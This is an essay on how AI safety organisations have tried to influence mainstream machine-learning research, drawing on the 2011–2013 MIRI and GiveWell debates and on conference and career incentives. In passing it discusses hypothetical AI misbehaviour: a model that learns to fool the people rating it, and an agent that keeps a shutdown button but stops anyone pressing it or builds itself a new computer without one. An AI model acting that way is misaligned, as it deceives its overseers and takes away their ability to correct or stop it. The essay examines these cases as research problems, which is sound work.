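# Can AI safety research influence mainstream machine-learning research?

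## What is being asked, and how did the dispute begin?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn abilities from data, without a programmer writing the rules. Nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) depends on it. AI safety research is a much smaller field that aims to keep AI systems, especially future and more capable ones, from causing serious harm. Since at least 2011, people who do or fund safety research have disagreed about how to influence the larger field. Some think they can change what machine-learning researchers do by producing results those researchers want to use. Others expect little from that and would rather do the safety work themselves or put the effort into outreach, meaning attempts to persuade the public, officials or researchers by means other than research results.

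Mainstream machine-learning research here means work aimed at the general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and its equivalent inside AI companies. The best-known conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, take place once a year. Authors submit a short paper by a fixed deadline, and several other researchers score it without seeing the authors' names. A few months later, the organisers accept a minority of the submissions. Authors often send a rejected paper straight to the next conference. Many also post their work on a preprint server, a public online archive without peer review, so colleagues can build on a result before any referee has approved it. Journals matter less than in most sciences. Employers judge young researchers largely by how many papers they have had accepted, and older ones by how often others cite them.

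Safety organisations are non-profits, university groups or company teams whose stated purpose is AI safety. The early ones grew up outside this system. One of the first was the Singularity Institute (SIAI), renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, whose staff did not need to publish conference papers to keep their jobs. Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed its staff for the charity evaluator GiveWell, reported that it spent about $500,000 a year and that $250,000 of its latest year's income came from one donor, the investor Peter Thiel. Its best-paid employee, at $80,000, was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and theorist with no university post. The institute wanted to lay the groundwork for "Friendly AI", a machine far more intelligent than people, with goals compatible with what people want. One of its main research questions was how a program could keep rewriting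 its own code without changing its overall goal.

### Four grades of influence

A safety organisation can influence the mainstream in at least four ways, which differ greatly in what they demand of the people influenced.

Citation is the slightest form of influence. In 2011 a commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's post *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* described a new philosophy dissertation from Rutgers University. Its introduction listed three inspirations: John Stuart Mill's "On Liberty", John Rawls's "Theory of Justice" and Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" (2001).

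Uptake is a more demanding kind of influence. It occurs when researchers whose aim is not safety use a method or test that came from safety research. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which of its outputs are better. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop it, and an engineer who only wants a more helpful chatbot has reason to use it.

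Influence can go beyond uptake and change which problems other people choose to work on. A doctoral student who would have spent four years making image classifiers more accurate might instead spend them making classifiers that signal when they are likely to be wrong.

The largest change is in the field's aims. Yudkowsky gave an example at a meeting in October 2013 (transcript in MIRI 2014). He said that AI researchers first look for algorithms that perform well and only afterwards try to make their workings intelligible; when that proves hard, they give up and use the algorithms anyway. He compared the difference between this approach and one that put intelligibility first to the difference between existing charities and charities designed first to be transparent to GiveWell and only second to be effective.

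Researchers can cite a work without changing their aims, because a citation takes only a line and they may want only one idea from the work. The Rutgers student wrote about how to act when unsure which moral view is right, and was interested in strategies that help with a wide range of goals. None of that requires an opinion about AI. Other papers of the time cited Yudkowsky's tutorial on Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability. The tutorial is not about safety. Uptake can also occur without a change in aims. A company can adopt RLHF to sell a better product and leave its other plans as they were.

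Even when a field changes its aims, safety organisations may not have caused the change. The field might have turned to safety because its products had failed in public. Counterfactual influence, the part of a change that would not have happened without the safety organisation's work, is what matters to anyone deciding where to put money or a career.

### The argument over journals, 2011–2012

In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the institute that he accepted many of its controversial premises but could not tell whether it had the right people. He saw few achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, commercial products or publications, and he doubted that its existing publications, which were in philosophy, were relevant. The staff answered that they were pushing to publish in academic journals. They were less sure about patents and products, because knowledge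 useful for building advanced AI might speed up the development of unsafe AI. Karnofsky thought this was too cautious and said that a group with real insight ought to be able to publish or sell something in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation.

Muehlhauser made the case for journals that same year in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011), a post on the web forum LessWrong. He had recently left a job in information technology to write about Friendly AI, and he became the institute's executive director before the year ended. He estimated that he had read 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, and he judged that the field had not yet caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking from around 2001. He suggested that one cause was that the institute had published nothing in established peer-reviewed journals in its ten years. He expected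 publication to impress donors, make the institute look less like a cult, save its staff from repeatedly answering the same elementary questions, and bring able outsiders to the problem. He also added a commenter's suggestion that journals would invite criticism, some of it correct.

Most of the post was practical advice, but its main example shows that the advice affected ideas as well as style. In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. He explained "volition" with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly guesses that it is in box A will choose A, but in Yudkowsky's sense wants box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had words for this. The person desires the box as a means and the diamond as an end,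 and is mistaken only about the means. But Yudkowsky also used "extrapolation" for changes in the ends themselves, such as those that might occur if people had grown up differently. Philosophers distinguish the two because they have different properties. A referee would have asked for this distinction, which would have made the theory clearer.

Yudkowsky was unpersuaded. He asked whether someone would still have to write a second essay explaining the ideas to anyone who wanted to know them, even after a philosophy journal had printed the paper. He added that the real audience was the general public and competent researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's), not philosophers. Muehlhauser replied in the same thread that the AGI researchers Yudkowsky had in mind read journals such as *Minds and Machines* and wrote in those journals' language.

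Neither man was talking about the mainstream as defined above. Muehlhauser listed only journals as target venues, mostly in machine ethics, cognitive science, philosophy and AGI, with a few general AI journals. He even saw it as an advantage that donors rank journals above conference papers. Machine-learning researchers tend to rank conference papers higher, so the plan could have met its own goals without reaching most of them.

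In April 2011 Muehlhauser posted four reasons against publishing in journals. Articles on websites, including Yudkowsky's essays and the preprints of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, seemed to have had more effect than journal articles. Journal articles also took a lot of time, money and expertise. Journal editors disliked novelty, and reviewers had biases. Finally, it was easier to work with established academics who had already cleared these hurdles, as the institute's Carl Shulman was doing. Some commenters replied that peer review usually improves a paper and gives readers from neighbouring fields a reason to trust it. Others pointed to publication delays approaching two years, and to Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in preprints that he never sent to a journal. Perelman's example is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was already a respected mathematician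 and specialists could check his proof line by line, which they could not do with the institute's informal arguments.

The dispute widened in June 2012, when another LessWrong contributor argued that academic papers were a terrible medium for discussing Friendly AI. Papers take months or years to appear, the contributor wrote, so ideas cannot build on one another quickly. Universities and journals select for conformity, which counts against an idea as strange as Friendly AI. Hardly anyone reads most papers, and paywalls block most people outside universities. The contributor added that the community's main ideas had come from conversations and mailing lists, not papers.

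Muehlhauser conceded much of this but denied that it mattered. He agreed that almost all discussion of Friendly AI happened elsewhere, and wrote that he had just had a three-hour conversation that covered more than a twenty-page paper could. But he argued that papers had other uses. Busy scientists receive many crank theories and use peer review to decide what to read. Writing for publication had also forced the institute's staff to be clear and to connect their claims to existing evidence. As for conformity, some journals were willing to print this kind of work, and a researcher whose career did not depend on a particular journal could try another. Muehlhauser no longer agreed with either of his posts from the year before.

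The critic then asked who had actually come to the subject through a peer-reviewed paper. Muehlhauser answered that several important people had, but he felt free to name only two, both of whom he said had come through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". This is thin evidence, and it concerns people who joined the cause after reading a paper. His list of reasons to publish did not include producing original research. Nobody in the exchange gave an example of a machine-learning researcher who had used one of the institute's results.

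### The October 2013 meeting

Recruits matter most if a safety group intends to build the safe machine itself, but if other people will build it, the group needs influence over them. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, wrote that it could either use a theory of friendliness to build an AI or spread the theory so that others would build theirs safely. He saw a difficulty with the second option, since a developer reckless enough to launch a dangerous system for power would be unlikely to apply a theory that slowed the project down. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, leaned towards supplying others. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, he asked for insights and tools that would make AGI development safer, such as hidden "tripwires" that shut a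 system down when it departs from expected behaviour.

On 27 October 2013, five people met to debate the matter. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser represented MIRI. Karnofsky was by then co-chief executive of GiveWell. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI published a 62-page edited transcript and a summary that all five agreed to.

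Yudkowsky observed that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and showed no sign of starting, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing an AGI project results thirty years later that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to care far more about safety than those of any existing project did, and from the first day of design. He therefore wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves rather than try to influence others.

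This position depends on the technical premise that safety has to be built in from the foundations. Yudkowsky allowed that a well-understood piece of ordinary machine learning, such as a vision system, could be part of a Friendly AI, but he did not think anyone could add friendliness to a finished system. Steinhardt instead proposed a sliding scale, in which the more technical work safety researchers do in advance, the later in development someone can add the results. If safety must go in at the start, less technical work is needed but far more persuasion. The grade of influence required therefore depends on when safety can be added. Uptake of a good method may be enough if safety can go in late, but otherwise the builders' aims have to change.

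The participants also disagreed about whom to recruit. MIRI ran workshops on problems in mathematical logic, which appealed to mathematicians, but Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the work. Karnofsky thought MIRI was courting whichever academics would listen, and should spend more of its time with Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on AI. He believed MIRI could do a great deal of good by raising the standing of the issue "in the right academic community". He thought the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky trained himself, and needed a large, decentralised field of brilliant people, as string theory has. Muehlhauser saw the choice of academics as a question of tactics, and found the complaint puzzling because he already considered engaging academics a large part of his job. He had moved MIRI towards technical research partly because academics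 responded to it better than to work on strategy.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether academics would be good at AI safety research. Karnofsky thought they lacked only the habit of choosing problems by importance, and would do well if some other motive brought them in. Yudkowsky suspected several other deficiencies. He said that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI did not attack their own proposals as a computer security specialist would. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that he was judging newcomers in a field that barely existed, and Karnofsky added that people get much smarter about a subject once it gains some credibility. The objection is fair, because offhand remarks from people who have spent a few hours on a problem are weak evidence of what a discipline could do in ten years. But Karnofsky had no better evidence for his own optimism, and admitted that nobody could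 test either claim.

In the transcript, Yudkowsky also raised two objections to Karnofsky's plan that did not depend on anyone's opinion of academics. First, he could not imagine a world in which everyone knew how to build a friendly AGI but nobody had known how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. Second, he estimated that nine-tenths of the work on Friendly AI was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard, so researchers who published openly would give careless developers much of what they needed. Karnofsky answered that people had agreed before to hold back dangerous technologies, often under government control, and that the best course was to persuade Steinhardt's community to be careful and to work on the problem.

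They did not settle it. Karnofsky proposed dropping the subject of academia because time was short, and the group went on to argue about how finished a research problem must be before an outsider will take it up.

In one exchange that day, Steinhardt argued that even before machines surpassed humans, people would have good reason to get the way an AI acquires its goals right. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt first said he did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in thirty years. Steinhardt then predicted that as people gave AI more complicated tasks, with goals too hard to write down by hand, they would look for other ways to specify the goals. He added that some researchers already had programs that watched an expert drive and inferred which goals would explain the driving, though he granted that this work was nowhere near a solution to the general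 problem. RLHF is the kind of method Steinhardt had in mind, and AI companies were using it widely within ten years. But Yudkowsky also worried that a machine that learns what makes people approve would learn how to fool them, and the adoption of RLHF does not remove that worry.

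## Why do machine-learning researchers favour work that pays off soon?

In January 2014, Muehlhauser and Steinhardt discussed why MIRI found it hard to interest AI researchers in long-term safety. The published notes, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014), paraphrase both men. Muehlhauser said that the researchers he approached had usually never looked at the arguments, and that they did not want to spend time on an issue that would not affect their lives in the next five years. Some told him that human-level AI was 300 years away, but when he asked what they had read on the question, they said it just seemed a long way off.

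Five years is a long time for most research projects. In machine learning, a researcher's publication horizon, the time within which a project has to yield a publishable result, is often less than a year. This is due to a combination of how long people's jobs last, how conferences choose papers, and which results other researchers can recognise as progress.

### Fixed terms and frequent deadlines

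Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the field's work, and their posts end on a fixed date. A doctorate usually takes four to six years and a postdoctoral post one to three. In the United States, a new professor has about six years to earn a permanent position. A student with four years of funding who applies for jobs in the final year has roughly three years to produce results that can help those applications. A result that arrives in the fifth year may be just as useful to the world, but it comes too late to help the student get a job in that round.

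Many authors do not stay long enough to finish a slow project. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, tracked everyone who had a computer-science paper on arXiv, the largest preprint server. Of about 156,000 authors in 2021, 56 per cent had no computer-science paper there in 2025, and about two-thirds of the 2025 authors had arrived since 2021. Some of these arrivals were already experienced, since roughly three-quarters of the people who joined the server between 2010 and 2024 had published elsewhere before. But beginners often left too. Authors whose first computer-science paper included an experienced co-author were 19 percentage points, or 1.37 times, more likely to publish again within three years than authors who started on teams of newcomers, which implies rates of about 71 and 52 per cent.

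Machine-learning researchers have a chance to publish at a large general conference every few months. MyHuiban's *Conference Information* gives 4 May as the submission deadline for NeurIPS 2026, 24 September as the date for decisions and 6 December as the start of the conference. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives 22 January as that conference's deadline. ICLR, the third large general conference, has its deadline between those two. Nobody has to meet all three deadlines, and papers are equally welcome however long the work took. But a researcher on a six-month project can always aim for a deadline that is close, while a colleague on an 18-month project lets four or five pass with nothing to submit.

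Long projects are also more likely to be scooped, meaning that someone else publishes the result first. If the risk were, hypothetically, 3 per cent a month, a six-month project would have an 83 per cent chance of finishing first and an 18-month project 58 per cent. Preprints let researchers establish priority on the day they finish, but they don't protect unfinished work, and they let rivals build on the latest results sooner.

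Even finished work can lose its value while it waits to be published. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the present conference system cannot last. They estimate that the life cycle of AI research is often less than seven months, the time between the NeurIPS deadline and the conference. They write that work is now commonly out of date by the time it is presented, and that a paper rejected once may no longer be novel enough for the next conference. Their seven-month figure is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

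The risk of being scooped depends on how many other researchers are working on the same problem, so it is not in itself a reason to avoid safety research. Hardly anyone else may be working on a neglected safety problem, which gives a researcher tired of racing to publish first some reason to move to one, if the work can still produce papers.

### A quarter of the papers get in

Submissions have grown very fast, while the share that conferences accept has stayed near a quarter. The 2025 NeurIPS figures below come from the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and the 2026 figure comes from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). The ICLR figures come from the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026) and its retrospective on the review process (ICLR, 2026). The ICML figures come from Paper Copilot's *ICML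 2025 Venue Overview* and the official fact sheet (ICML, 2026).

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | – | – |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

Submissions to ICML doubled in a year, and Arbuzov and colleagues expect ICLR 2027 to receive more than 60,000. Some unofficial counts for 2026 are higher still. The ICLR acceptance rate also doesn't show how many papers move between conferences. Authors withdrew 5,042 of that year's papers before a decision, and the organisers accepted 39 per cent of the remaining 13,763. Many of the withdrawn papers were presumably submitted to another conference.

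Whether a conference accepts a paper depends heavily on chance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues built a simulation that reproduces this level of disagreement, defining a paper's quality as what all readers' judgements of it have in common. In their model, a paper between the top 10 and top 25 per cent in quality has a 51 per cent chance of acceptance. A paper in the top 0.5 per cent has a 98 per cent chance of acceptance, but only a 37 per cent chance of being singled out by the conference for special attention.

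Those numbers give authors a reason to stop early. Two decent papers yield on average slightly more than one acceptance, while one paper in the top 0.5 per cent yields slightly less than one. An author who spends an extra year lifting a decent paper into the top 0.5 per cent therefore gains no acceptances over an author who writes two decent ones. The model leaves out the citations and reputation that an outstanding paper brings later, but a student who needs a job next year cannot wait for those.

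Unreliable review scores can also lead people to submit more borderline papers in the hope of a lucky draw, as ICML's organisers warned when they introduced a policy asking authors to rank their own papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the conference's programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, complained of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers from the same authors with small variations on one theme, and threatened to reject such papers without review.

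### Counting papers

Employers pay attention to how many papers researchers publish. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, ICLR's chairs explained that institutions have to decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing time, but the true impact of research is often visible only years later, so they use publication as a signal in the meantime. The chairs added that as jobs become more competitive, established researchers as well as newcomers feel pressure to use AI tools to produce more papers than anyone can review. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a 2026 critique of ICML's reviewing, more bluntly describes the outcome of the whole process as a set of "papers acceptable to go on one's CV".

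ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions for 2027. The chairs wrote that they find it hard to imagine how anyone could contribute meaningfully to that many. But fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors submitted more than that the year before, so the most prolific authors cannot account for the large number of submissions.

Estimates of how much the ordinary researcher's output has risen depend on the counting method. Chen and colleagues divided the number of papers at leading AI conferences by the number of professors in the field. They found more than 4.5 papers per professor a year, double the figure a decade earlier and more than twice the rate in other parts of computer science. Professors write most of their papers with students, so this measures a research group's output more than an individual's.

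Counting all authors, Li and colleagues found that the average computer-science author on arXiv appeared on 1.54 papers a year in 2010–2012 and 2.36 in 2023–2025, a rise of 53 per cent. Over the same period, the average number of authors on a paper rose by 80 per cent, from 2.64 to 4.75. If each paper is divided equally among its authors, the average person's output fell from 0.58 to 0.50 papers a year. By this measure, growth in the number of authors explained 99 per cent of the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025.

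These results are evidence against the claim that everyone is writing papers faster, but they don't rule out an effect of incentives, because the average combines two groups. People who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41 per cent, while a large inflow of newcomers, who published about a third as much as continuing authors, held the average down. Part of the 41 per cent may be ordinary career progress, since people who stay in a field tend to gain students and collaborators. But a committee still compares candidates with those who stayed, whatever the reason for their higher output.

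The gains were also uneven. Among researchers who had been in the top 5 per cent for first-author papers and were still publishing, mean output rose by about a third from 2021 to 2025, but the median stayed at two papers a year. Li and colleagues therefore warned employers and funders not to raise their expectations in line with the mean. If a committee ignored the warning, it would demand an increase that the typical strong researcher has not achieved, and the easiest way to meet that demand is to choose shorter projects.

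### What can be measured, and what looks impressive

Researchers also need to know whether a project is succeeding before they have spent a year on it. With a benchmark, a shared test with a score, they can see within hours whether a change has helped, and reviewers can easily see the improvement. Many safety problems have had no such test. In the 2014 conversation, Steinhardt gave an example from program analysis. Specialists were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but writing a requirement that captures what people intuitively want was much harder. Steinhardt said the specialists would have been delighted to see progress on this, but few of them worked on it because they thought it very hard and saw no good approach. He suggested that MIRI would attract more interest by inventing a good measure of progress, since "people tend to work on what they can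 evaluate".

Researchers' choice of topic also affects how much influence they have later. In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often about AI on LessWrong, argued in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* that any advance in AI is harmful if it brings superintelligence closer without helping to make it share human values. A commenter replied that a typical AI researcher who accepted this would not leave the field, and might at most change topic. But the field rewards demonstrations of impressive capabilities, the commenter wrote, so researchers who avoid the topics that lead to them will end up in less prestigious jobs, with less influence over the best students of the next generation.

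The comment describes a filter that works even if many researchers care about the long term. Researchers who act on that concern move to the margins, which leaves the others to train the next cohort in the old idea of good work. A forum comment is not evidence of how strong the filter is, but it does explain why private agreement, which Muehlhauser sometimes won, need not affect what a department teaches or whom it hires. Dai first suggested, among other things, persuading promising researchers to take up other careers or hiring them to work in secret. The commenter answered that these suggestions missed the difficulty, and that the best hope was to let researchers use their existing skills to act on their changed beliefs in a way that "doesn't kill their careers". Dai agreed that this was a hard problem worth thinking about.

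### Steinhardt's defence of the next problem

Steinhardt did not accept that short horizons were a failing. He told Muehlhauser that people have long tried to predict distant events, and that even the best were terrible at it. In practice, he said, it works better to identify the next challenges and tackle them. His own work would be the same whether human-level AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away. According to the notes, he allowed that it might be different if human-level AI was 10 years away, but he thought that very unlikely.

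Muehlhauser objected that people cannot avoid forecasting. Someone who saves for retirement is betting that AI will not overturn the economy within 15 years, and a business owner has to guess where the market will be in five years even though such guesses are often wrong. He also thought that when AI arrives should affect what people work on. If it were more than 150 years away, people who wanted to protect the future should perhaps work on biological threats instead. Steinhardt partly agreed, saying that an estimate should affect which field or subfield a person enters but not which problems they choose within it.

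That concession matters more than it seems to, because new doctoral students choose a subfield, and the skills and contacts they acquire in those years shape their work for decades. If forecasts are relevant to that choice, they are relevant to the decision that safety organisations most want to influence.

The poor record of forecasters also supports a weaker conclusion than Steinhardt's, because it is as much a reason to distrust a researcher who is sure that AI is 300 years away as one who is sure it is ten. Someone who has no idea when AI will arrive should give some weight to early dates, and research that takes 15 years to mature has to start before anyone is certain. Steinhardt treated ten years as an unlikely exception. By 2026, reputable conferences had accepted papers produced by AI systems, as Raffel notes in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*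 (2026). A student who began a doctorate in 2014 was then barely a third of the way through a normal career.

The rest of his argument holds up better. He wanted researchers to work on increasingly difficult problems, along a scale from today's systems to those of a few decades later, and he named several that would help with safety whenever advanced AI arrived. One was to give people better tools for interpreting what a system has learned. Interpretability has since become a busy field, and researchers could have taken it up in 2014 without predicting what AI would be like in 2050. He granted that the work useful on easier problems may differ in kind from the work needed on harder ones, and Muehlhauser thought this would be common. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, but Muehlhauser did not expect this to be possible with a self-improving AI.

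Steinhardt's own example exposes the weakest point in the defence. He considered writing formal requirements a fundamental next problem and thought the tools to start on it existed, yet few people were working on it. If researchers reliably worked on the next important difficulty, more of them would already have been working on this one. They work instead on the next difficulty with a visible way forward, which is only sometimes the next important one. Steinhardt's advice to MIRI was consistent with this. He told Muehlhauser to show researchers a well-defined "next core difficulty" rather than ask them to enter a general area because it would matter in the long run. But someone has to define that difficulty, and doing so brings few publications.

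### A career in numbers

An invented example shows how strong these incentives can be. A researcher has 36 months before their next job application and works on one project at a time. Their expected number of papers is the number of projects they can finish in that time multiplied by the chance that a conference accepts each one.

| Type of project | Length | Projects in 36 months | Chance of acceptance | Expected papers | Chance of no paper at all |
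|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 0.4% |
| Safety, without help | 18 months | 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 36% |
| Safety, with data and code supplied | 6 months | 6 | 50% | 3.0 | 1.6% |

A researcher can expect 3.6 papers from ordinary projects and 0.8 from unaided safety projects, so each safety paper must be worth 4.5 times as much to their career for the two to pay off equally. If a safety organisation has already collected the data and written the code, so that a project takes six months and has an even chance of acceptance, the expected number of safety papers rises to 3.0 and the ratio falls to 1.2. A researcher with a mild interest in safety might accept a ratio of 1.2, but would need to feel something close to a calling to accept 4.5.

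Most of the improvement comes from shortening projects. If the safety organisation raised the chance of acceptance from 40 to 50 per cent but projects still took 18 months, the ratio would be 3.6. If it cut projects to six months but acceptance stayed at 40 per cent, the ratio would be 1.5. On these assumptions, a tool that saves a student a year of preparation is much more useful than advice on how to satisfy reviewers.

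The chance of finishing with no paper at all, shown in the last column of the table, matters as much as the averages, because that outcome may end a career. The chance is 36 per cent for the researcher with two long projects and almost zero for the researcher with six short ones. A researcher with a permanent post can take that risk, but usually not alone, because a professor's students do most of the experiments and face the 36-month limit even if the professor does not.

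The example's invented acceptance odds are generous, since real conferences accept about a quarter of submissions, but resubmission brings a paper's overall chances closer to them. If every rejected paper is resubmitted once at the same odds, and resubmitting takes no extra time, the yields become 5.0 for ordinary projects and 1.3 for unaided safety projects, and the ratio is still 3.9. A larger simplification is that the example counts all papers equally. One widely used result can make a researcher's reputation, so someone who expects a long safety project to produce one may be right to choose it. The example also assumes that aid lets a student finish the same research faster. Some safety problems will take more than six months however much code the student receives, and for those the ratio remains 4.5.

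### Researchers inside companies

Many of the most influential researchers work for AI companies, where they do not need to accumulate papers for a hiring committee. Pay is one attraction. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But product releases also give company researchers a reason to favour work that pays off soon. A result that is ready for the next model has an obvious use, while one that arrives two models later may concern a system the company has already replaced.

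Commercial pressure used to be weaker. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and later ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" and that people could still pursue research without a commercial application. He thought staying insulated would probably be harder now. Transformer dates the change to around 2022, when companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began turning their research into products and restricted what their staff could publish.

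The restrictions affect research before it starts. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not whether the work was sound. The former employee said this shaped which projects people would take on, because nobody wants to spend time on work they may never be able to publish. A former researcher there also told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than discussion of its downsides.

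If a researcher in the career example thinks a safety project has only an even chance of passing company review, the expected output of the aided project falls from 3.0 papers to 1.5. The ratio rises from 1.2 back to 2.4, although the research is no harder. This applies only to researchers who want to publish their work, and the evidence about review comes from unnamed former staff of a single company. Still, review can discourage safety research without blocking any papers, because researchers who expect trouble choose other projects. In those cases there is no rejected paper to cite as evidence.

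David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join industry to work on the most advanced systems, and that their work feels less relevant without access to them. Some company employees report having little more access than academics, so this belief may be exaggerated. Even so, it leads people who care about advanced AI to take jobs where release schedules and publication review apply.

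Outside the companies, safety organisations that study the newest models have also shortened their time horizons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. NeurIPS took nearly five months to reach its decisions in 2026. *Rejoinder* (2026), a contribution to a debate about peer review at ICML, likewise says that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek issue research reports because they cannot wait for referees.

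Hilton described another motive, specific to safety researchers. Those who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. A strong concern for the long term can therefore lead them to plan over as short a period as a doctoral student does. It can also lead them to present their work in a form that mainstream researchers seldom read, so it gets less outside scrutiny.

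### AI agents and the length of a project

AI systems that search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft text should make each project shorter. At conferences, the main visible effect is more papers. Raffel thinks AI is probably speeding up many parts of research, and takes rising submission numbers as indirect evidence because the effect is hard to measure directly. ICLR's chairs note that much of the growth came before AI tools were good enough to play a large part, but that the barrier has since dropped and people who do not understand a subject can now generate "paper-shaped objects" about it. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, reports that preprint servers face the same rise in submissions and that arXiv has responded with a cap on individual submissions.

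Faster work makes long projects more attractive relative to short ones only if agents speed up the long projects more. If agents halve the length of every project in the career example, the researcher can finish twelve ordinary projects or four unaided safety projects in 36 months. The yields double to 7.2 and 1.6, and the ratio stays at 4.5. If agents instead cut ordinary projects from six months to three, but safety projects only from 18 months to 12, the ratio rises to 6.

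It is reasonable to expect something like this at first, because an agent can try hundreds of variations on a problem that has a score but helps less with deciding what the score should be. ICLR's chairs think that current AI systems have poor taste in research questions even when their results are correct. But agents can collect data and write code, the preparation that made safety projects slow in the example. A student who can get a test environment built in a week no longer has to wait for a safety organisation to supply one. The ratio could then fall towards 1.5 without outside help, and the scarce contribution would be a problem stated clearly enough for the student or the agent to begin.

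## How must a safety problem be posed before others take it up?

Before researchers can work on a safety problem, someone has to turn a worry about future machines into a question they can answer in a project. The participants in the October 2013 meeting disagreed about how much of that work a safety organisation must do itself.

### Plain English or a half-solved problem

Yudkowsky said his main difficulty was coming up with a set of sufficiently well-explained problems. Amodei thought this was the wrong thing to attempt. In MIRI's transcript, he suggested explaining why people should care and adding enough "English language details" for them to understand the problem, since they were smart enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky granted that this might work but did not expect it to, and thought testing it would take a lot of resources. He believed he had to solve 80 per cent of a problem before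 someone else would do the last 20.

According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Steinhardt agreed with Amodei, reasoning that academic training teaches people to formalise a problem once they understand it. He was less definite during the conversation itself, where he expected Yudkowsky's method to attract more people because a mostly solved problem offers a "free paper" to whoever finishes it. Yudkowsky then lowered his own figure for one problem MIRI had been working on, the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in logic that stops a program from fully trusting a successor that reasons as it does. He said that stating this problem had been perhaps 50 per cent of the work, since he and a colleague had tried to finish it and failed. In the summary he added that he treasured people who could formalise a problem from a description but did not intend to rely on finding them.

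The percentages were guesses, but the group went on to try it out. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying AI that keeps a working shutdown button. Steinhardt soon offered a formal version in which a machine reads a digit every thousand steps or so and must halt if the digit is 1. Yudkowsky objected that this described the computer and not the mind running on it, which would build itself a new computer without the button as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that pursues its goal as well as it can while always keeping the button. Yudkowsky answered that this agent would keep the button but stop anyone from pressing it. He wanted an agent that would let people switch it off even though it would then achieve less.

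Steinhardt concluded that the problem had an easy version, which was not very interesting, and a hard one that depended on other unsolved problems, such as how to describe an AI that is part of the world it reasons about. He would solve the easy version first, list what went wrong when he tried the hard one, and pick from that list a difficulty with few prerequisites. Yudkowsky called this approach reasonable.

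The exchange gives some support to each side. Amodei was right that a trained researcher can formalise a plain description quickly. But Steinhardt's first attempts left out the part Yudkowsky cared about, and he learned this because Yudkowsky was there to object. Someone working alone from the same description could have solved the first version and published the solution.

### What a score adds

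The two men were looking for a precise statement in logic or mathematics. Machine-learning researchers more often define a problem by supplying data or a simulated environment, along with a rule for scoring results. They have little theory that predicts which methods will work, so they try many ideas and keep the ones that score better. Attempts to treat the field as applied mathematics have tended to disappoint. For example, researchers spent years on the geometry of vision, but the big advances in recognising objects came from learning from large collections of images.

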